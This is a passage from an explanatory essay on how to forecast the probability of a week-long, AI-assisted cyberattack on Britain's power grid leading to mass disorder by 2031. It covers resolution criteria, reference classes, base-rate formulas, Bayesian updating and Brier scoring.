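- **Duration:** The same homes stay without power for seven days, ignoring any restoration that lasts less than six hours.
- **Payments:** Card spending in the affected area falls at least 80% below its level in the same week a year earlier.
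- **Cause:** Within two years, the government or an independent inquiry concludes that attackers caused the outage, and that AI did work they could not otherwise have done in time.
- **Disorder:** Within 14 days of the attack, police lose control of parts of at least three cities for three days running. Burglaries, robberies and violent crimes in the affected area also reach three times their average for the same fortnight in the previous three years.

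Other thresholds would be just as reasonable, but the forecaster has to choose them before the event. The words "the same homes" matter because a country that rations electricity may cut off each district for a few hours in turn. In *Exceedance Probabilities and Recurrence Intervals for Extended Power Outages*, Ericson, Cox and colleagues (2022) had data on how many American customers were without power at any moment, but not which ones. They assumed that the same customers stayed off throughout, which would make rotating power cuts look like one long outage.

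The criteria also need a way to check the cause, because early reports are often wrong. On 26 November 2026, parts of Israel lost power for about 20 minutes, and the electricity company blamed a short circuit, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026). The next morning, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) repeated a newspaper report of a cyberattack on the grid but warned that nobody had confirmed the cause.

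"AI-assisted" is the hardest part to judge. By 2031 nearly every attacker will probably use AI for something, so the term excludes very few attacks unless it requires that the AI's help was essential. Investigators may never find out whether the help was essential. A careful forecaster would therefore also publish the probability that any deliberate attack, with or without AI, causes the same events.

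The arrival of soldiers should not count as disorder, since governments often send them as a precaution. Crimes should be dated by when they happened, not when victims reported them.

Official scales don't always solve these problems. The US government grades cyber incidents from Level 0 to Level 5, or "Black". *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) explains that Level 5 is for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. Because the threat only has to be imminent, officials could declare Level 5 without any home losing power.

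It helps to try the criteria on past events, ignoring place and date. Spain's 2025 blackout fails on duration, cause and disorder. Venezuela's 2019 blackout comes closer because it lasted for days and led to serious looting. It still fails on cause, because no independent inquiry confirmed the government's claim of a cyberattack.

### Separating the attack from the response

The prediction combines an attack with a claim about how people would react to it:

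P(attack and disorder) = P(attack) × P(disorder, given the attack)

Engineers and security researchers know most about the first probability, while police officers and sociologists know most about the second. Someone could reasonably think the attack is fairly likely but that most people would stay calm.

Power and card payments belong in the same step. Shops' card readers, cash machines and phone masts all need electricity, so a week without power would stop most card payments in the area. Multiplying a small chance of a power failure by a small chance of a payment failure would treat them as independent and make the attack look far too unlikely. Payments can also fail without a power cut, as they did in July 2022, when a fault at the telecoms company Rogers stopped Canada's main debit card system for most of a day.

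The forecaster also has to say whether the attack also targets the police. Britain's latest list of national risks includes a cyberattack on the police that could weaken frontline policing, with the worst effects lasting several days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. An attack on both the grid and the police would be harder to carry out but much more likely to lead to disorder.

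### How often the power fails for a week

Week-long power outages happen regularly in the United States, but seldom to any one household. Ericson and colleagues, who work at two American national laboratories, estimated that a customer (a single metered home or business) in the 48 contiguous states loses power for more than a week about once in 790 years. The estimate is once in 290 years in the South, where hurricanes are common, and once in 2,517 years in the East.

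The figure for the East is so low partly because the data start after Hurricane Sandy, which caused long outages across the Northeast in 2012. Ericson and colleagues point this out and warn that all their estimates for the longest outages are very uncertain. A single storm can leave millions of customers without power, so a few years of data contain only a handful of separate events.

We also can't use a rate for one customer as the rate for a country. An average of one long outage per customer in 790 years could mean that one customer in 790 has a long outage every year, or that the whole country loses power once in 790 years. But the average does limit how often a national outage can happen. If at least a third of all customers must lose power for the event to count, it can happen at most three times in 790 years, which is at most a 1.9% chance in five years.

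The true rate from storms is almost certainly much lower, because a storm hits only part of a large country. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene cut power to 5.9 million customers in ten states, according to the US Energy Information Administration. An outage-tracking website's *Major Power Outage Events* lists more than 7.4 million, and restoring power to 99% of them took until 12 October, about two weeks after the storm. Either figure is less than 5% of American customers, and most of those affected had power again within a week.

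British outages follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. The Cabinet Office's *Regional failure of the electricity network* gives Storm Arwen, in November 2021, as an example. More than a million homes lost power, but only about 4,000 were without it for over a week.

Since 2000, at least four rich democracies have had nationwide blackouts: Italy in 2003, and Spain, Portugal and Chile in 2025. Each time, most people had electricity again within about a day, and none of the blackouts was caused by an attack. There are about 30 rich democracies, so this is four blackouts in about 750 country-years over 25 years, which gives any one country about a 2.6% chance of a blackout in five years.

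Britain has never had a nationwide power failure. The news site The Record reported that the government's 2023 risk register gave one a 1–5% chance and noted that a cyberattack could cause it. In the worst plausible case, restoring power could take up to seven days, according to the trade magazine Professional Security. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still describes a national outage as unlikely but catastrophic.

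Such a figure can mislead if it is quoted without the period it covers. Officials assess malicious risks over two years, because those risks can change quickly, and other risks over five. At a constant rate, a 1–5% chance over two years would be a 2.5–12% chance over five.

Cyberattacks that cut off electricity are much rarer than storms. According to MRO, a body that monitors the reliability of part of the North American grid, Russian hackers caused outages at a Ukrainian utility in 2022, during the war and alongside physical attacks. In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack* recorded no successful attack on electricity infrastructure, only attempts in the 1990s. That may have changed. In August 2026, Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* relayed a report in *The Telegraph* that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small power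 plant. British officials said the wider grid was never at risk.

| Reference class | Past record | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One customer in the American South, out for over a week | Once in 290 years | 1.7% |
| One customer in the 48 states, out for over a week | Once in 790 years | 0.6% |
| One customer in the eastern US, out for over a week | Once in 2,517 years | 0.2% |
| One rich democracy, national failure of any length | At least 4 in 750 country-years | 2.6% |
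| One rich democracy, week-long national failure after a cyberattack | None | Can't be read from the record |

The estimated chance of disorder also depends on the reference class. Mass disorder has hardly ever followed long outages after storms, such as Helene or the 1998 Quebec ice storm. Disorder occurred in one of New York's three great blackouts and in well over half of the best-known cases in which a place lost most of its police. Nobody has compiled a complete list for any of these classes, so the last two rates mostly reflect which events people remember.

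### The dispute over reference classes

A sceptic can cite hurricanes as the right comparison, a pessimist can cite police strikes, and each can keep rejecting the other's choice. Forecasters call this "reference class tennis".

The philosopher Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that no reference class is uniquely right. A house in Florida is in the South, in a county that gets hurricanes, and perhaps on a hospital's power line, which engineers reconnect first. Each of these descriptions fits the house but gives a different frequency of long outages. Hájek thinks this problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance, not only those that define probability as a frequency. In his view, a probability is always relative to some condition, so a forecast of "2%" is incomplete until the forecaster states that condition.

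Better statistics help only when there are many predictions to make. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) that someone who predicts many cases can use statistical tools to reduce the problem, but not to settle any one case. For example, a power company with forecasts for a million homes can check them separately for coastal homes, rural homes and homes near hospitals, then correct the forecasts for any group where they are wrong on average. Nobody can do this for the attack, because it is a single case, in Britain between 2027 and 2031.

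Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in a 2021 forum post that people should stop using the phrase "outside view". The phrase originally meant starting from a base rate, and there is good evidence that doing so improves forecasts. But Kokotajlo noticed people also using it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that an idea sounded too strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he thought the phrase gave the other methods a good reputation that the evidence didn't support. He wanted people to name the method they were using, which would let others ask, for example, which reference class they had chosen and why.

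Kokotajlo didn't object to base rates, or even to most of the other methods, but some readers still thought he was going too far. One replied that people usually make clear what they mean, and that most intellectuals pay too little attention to past cases. That reader preferred the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", since there is always more than one. Others have pointed out that forecasting tournament questions also have many possible reference classes, yet forecasters who start from base rates do well. This reply is fair for questions about the next year or two, but weaker for events that have never happened.

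Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that a new name would help, because people would call their favourite comparison a "reference class" and keep using it. Under the stricter test he proposed, a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. Another commenter replied that this is a matter of degree, since even next year will differ somewhat from previous years.

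Yudkowsky's test is useful here, as long as the forecaster applies it separately to the attack and to people's response. Storms are a poor reference class for the attack because attackers, unlike a storm that has passed, can break in again as the power comes back. Storms are a better guide to how people would behave, because people on their sixth day without power face much the same problems whatever caused the outage, provided the police are still working and help can arrive from elsewhere.

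Kokotajlo is right that people should name their method, whether or not they keep the phrase "outside view". A forecaster can reduce the temptation to cheat by choosing several reference classes before calculating anything and publishing the full range of estimates.

### Estimating the chance of something new

No rich democracy has lost power for a week across much of its territory because of a cyberattack. The chance could still be above zero, and simple methods can estimate it from a record with no such events.

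Take ten rich democracies and divide the 25 years from 2002 to 2026 into five-year periods. This gives 50 cases, each as long as the forecast, with no attacks of this kind. Three methods give these answers:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | (0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) | 1.9% |
| Jeffreys estimate | (0 + 0.5) ÷ (50 + 1) | 1.0% |
| Rule of three | 3 ÷ 50 | At most about 6% |

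Laplace's rule gives a rough chance of success after a run of failures by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Jeffreys estimate, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds only half of each, so it stays closer to the actual record. Neither method is uniquely correct, and when the record contains no successes, the result depends heavily on which one the forecaster chooses. Here, Laplace's rule gives 1.9% and the Jeffreys estimate gives 1.0%.

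The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best guess. If the probability of an attack in each case is p, the chance of seeing no attacks in 50 cases is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, and is lower still for any higher p. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, 6%.

The choice of cases can matter more than the choice of formula. With 25 countries instead of ten, there are 125 cases and Laplace's rule gives 0.8%. If the chance of an attack had been 2% in each case, we would expect 2.5 attacks, and the chance of seeing none would be only 8%. This suggests that 2% is a bit high for the past.

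Adding cases doesn't always add information, though. Starting the record for the ten countries in 1952 would triple the number of cases and cut the estimate to 0.7%, but hackers couldn't attack a grid in 1955, so those early years add no evidence. Countries that buy the same equipment and face the same enemies also aren't fully independent, so 125 cases may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

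These formulas also become unreliable when the claim is too detailed. "The attack begins on a Monday" has never happened in the 50 cases, so Laplace's rule gives it a 1.9% chance. Every other day gets the same chance, so the seven versions add up to 13%, although together they describe the same event that had a 1.9% chance before. The rule therefore works best for a broad claim, such as "any attack that cuts power for a week".

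### Allowing for what AI has changed

The record up to 2026 mostly describes a world without capable AI agents. To allow for that, a forecaster can use Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 2% is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the evidence is five times as likely when the claim is true, odds of 1 to 49 become 5 to 49, which is a probability of 5/54, or about 9%.

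The best ratios come from a track record. The Political Instability Task Force's model gave a warning before 86% of crises and in 19% of the cases that stayed stable, a ratio of about 4.5. A warning raised the chance of a crisis from 1.7% to 7%. A ratio near five can be realistic, but the researchers needed more than 1,200 cases to measure it.

There is no such record for AI and power grids. Suppose the new evidence is that AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026. To get a ratio, a forecaster has to estimate how likely those break-ins would be if a week-long attack happens by 2031, and how likely they would be if it doesn't. Capable agents might well break into systems in either case.

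| Chance of the break-ins if an attack is coming | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | A 2% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 2% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 9% |
| 90% | 3% | 30 | 38% |

All these inputs are guesses, and someone who already expects disaster will find the last row plausible. People can easily choose a ratio that gives the answer they want and then present the result as mathematics.

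Counting the same evidence more than once is another common mistake. A break-in, the news coverage of it and an expert's alarm about it are mostly one piece of evidence. A forecaster who gave each a ratio of five would multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability from 2% to 72%.

One safeguard is to calculate how the opposite evidence would have changed the estimate. If a year with break-ins has a 50% chance when an attack is coming and a 10% chance when it isn't, a quiet year has a 50% chance in the first case and 90% in the second. The likelihood ratio for a quiet year is then 0.56, which lowers an estimate of 2% to 1.1%. It would be inconsistent to raise the estimate after a year with break-ins but not lower it after a quiet one.

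Britain's grid operator studied the blackout in Spain and Portugal and found the British system highly resilient to the factors behind it, according to the UK government's *NESO’s North Hyde report*. This is a reason to lower the estimate for accidents, but a weaker reason to lower the one for attacks, because attackers can look for weak points that an accident would be unlikely to hit.

### Putting the numbers together

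The inputs in this table are illustrative. They show how the calculation works and are not a forecast for Britain.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the attack, from the past record | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio for what AI has changed | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Chance of the attack after updating | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| Chance of mass disorder, given the attack | 5% | 15% | 40% |
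| Chance of both within five years | 0.01% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The low and high columns are extreme because all the inputs in each column push the estimate in the same direction. Even so, two reasonable people could reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten without either making an arithmetic error.

The middle figure of 0.3% is for one country. If 25 rich democracies each had that chance, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 7% chance of it happening in at least one of them. People often confuse the claim that it could happen in Britain with the very different claim that it could happen somewhere.

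The final answer depends most on the chance of the attack. With the other input held at its middle value, the answer ranges from 0.03% to 1.4% between the low and high figures for the attack, but only from 0.1% to 0.8% between those for disorder. The most useful thing to study about the attack is how long the power would stay off. Countries have lost power for a day several times, and a determined attacker might manage to cause that, but keeping the power off for a week would be much harder.

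Experts don't agree on how long repairs would take. Skinner quotes the law professor William Banks, who thinks customers could be without power for "days or weeks" after a successful attack. From the end of 2026, British rules require the grid operator to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all of it within five days. If the operator can meet that standard during an attack, the outage would be too short to count. If attackers destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, some areas could be without power for much longer.

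### Early signs

The clearest warning would be a cyberattack that cuts power to homes in a rich democracy at peace, even for an hour. The British power plant's four-day shutdown was a lesser warning, since it stopped a generator without affecting the grid. A blackout would be more worrying if the attackers got back in while engineers were restoring power, or disabled emergency phone lines at the same time.

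Other signs concern how well a country could respond to an outage. Regular drills that restart part of the grid from a complete shutdown would show whether the five-day target is realistic. Sweden's central bank has been working with banks and shops so that people can buy essentials by card when the network is down. If other countries do the same, more people would be able to pay for food during a long outage.

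A run of alarming headlines is a much weaker sign. Skinner reports that within about a week in November 2026, the United States had a day-long Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and bank outages that disrupted transactions, and that people began to discuss doomsday. Officials found no evidence that the incidents were connected or malicious. Large computer systems fail often enough that several will sometimes fail in the same week by chance.

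### Grading the forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if it doesn't happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.000009 | 0.994 |
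| 3.7% | 0.0014 | 0.927 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If Britain gets through 2031 without the attack, the forecasters who said 0.3% and 3.7% will both have nearly perfect Brier scores, even though one thought the attack was 12 times as likely as the other did. If the true chance is 3.7%, a forecaster who says 0.3% will score only about 0.001 worse on average than one who says 3.7%, so the Brier score gives forecasters little reason to work hard on rare disasters.

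A better test is to have the same people forecast smaller events that happen more often. They could estimate, for each of 25 countries and each year, the chance that hackers cut power to at least 10,000 homes, that a national payment system fails for a day, or that police lose control of part of a city during a blackout. Someone who gives such an event a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while someone who gives it 10% scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. After five years they would have answered 375 questions, and even a modest difference in skill should be visible long before anyone knows whether the week-long attack will happen.
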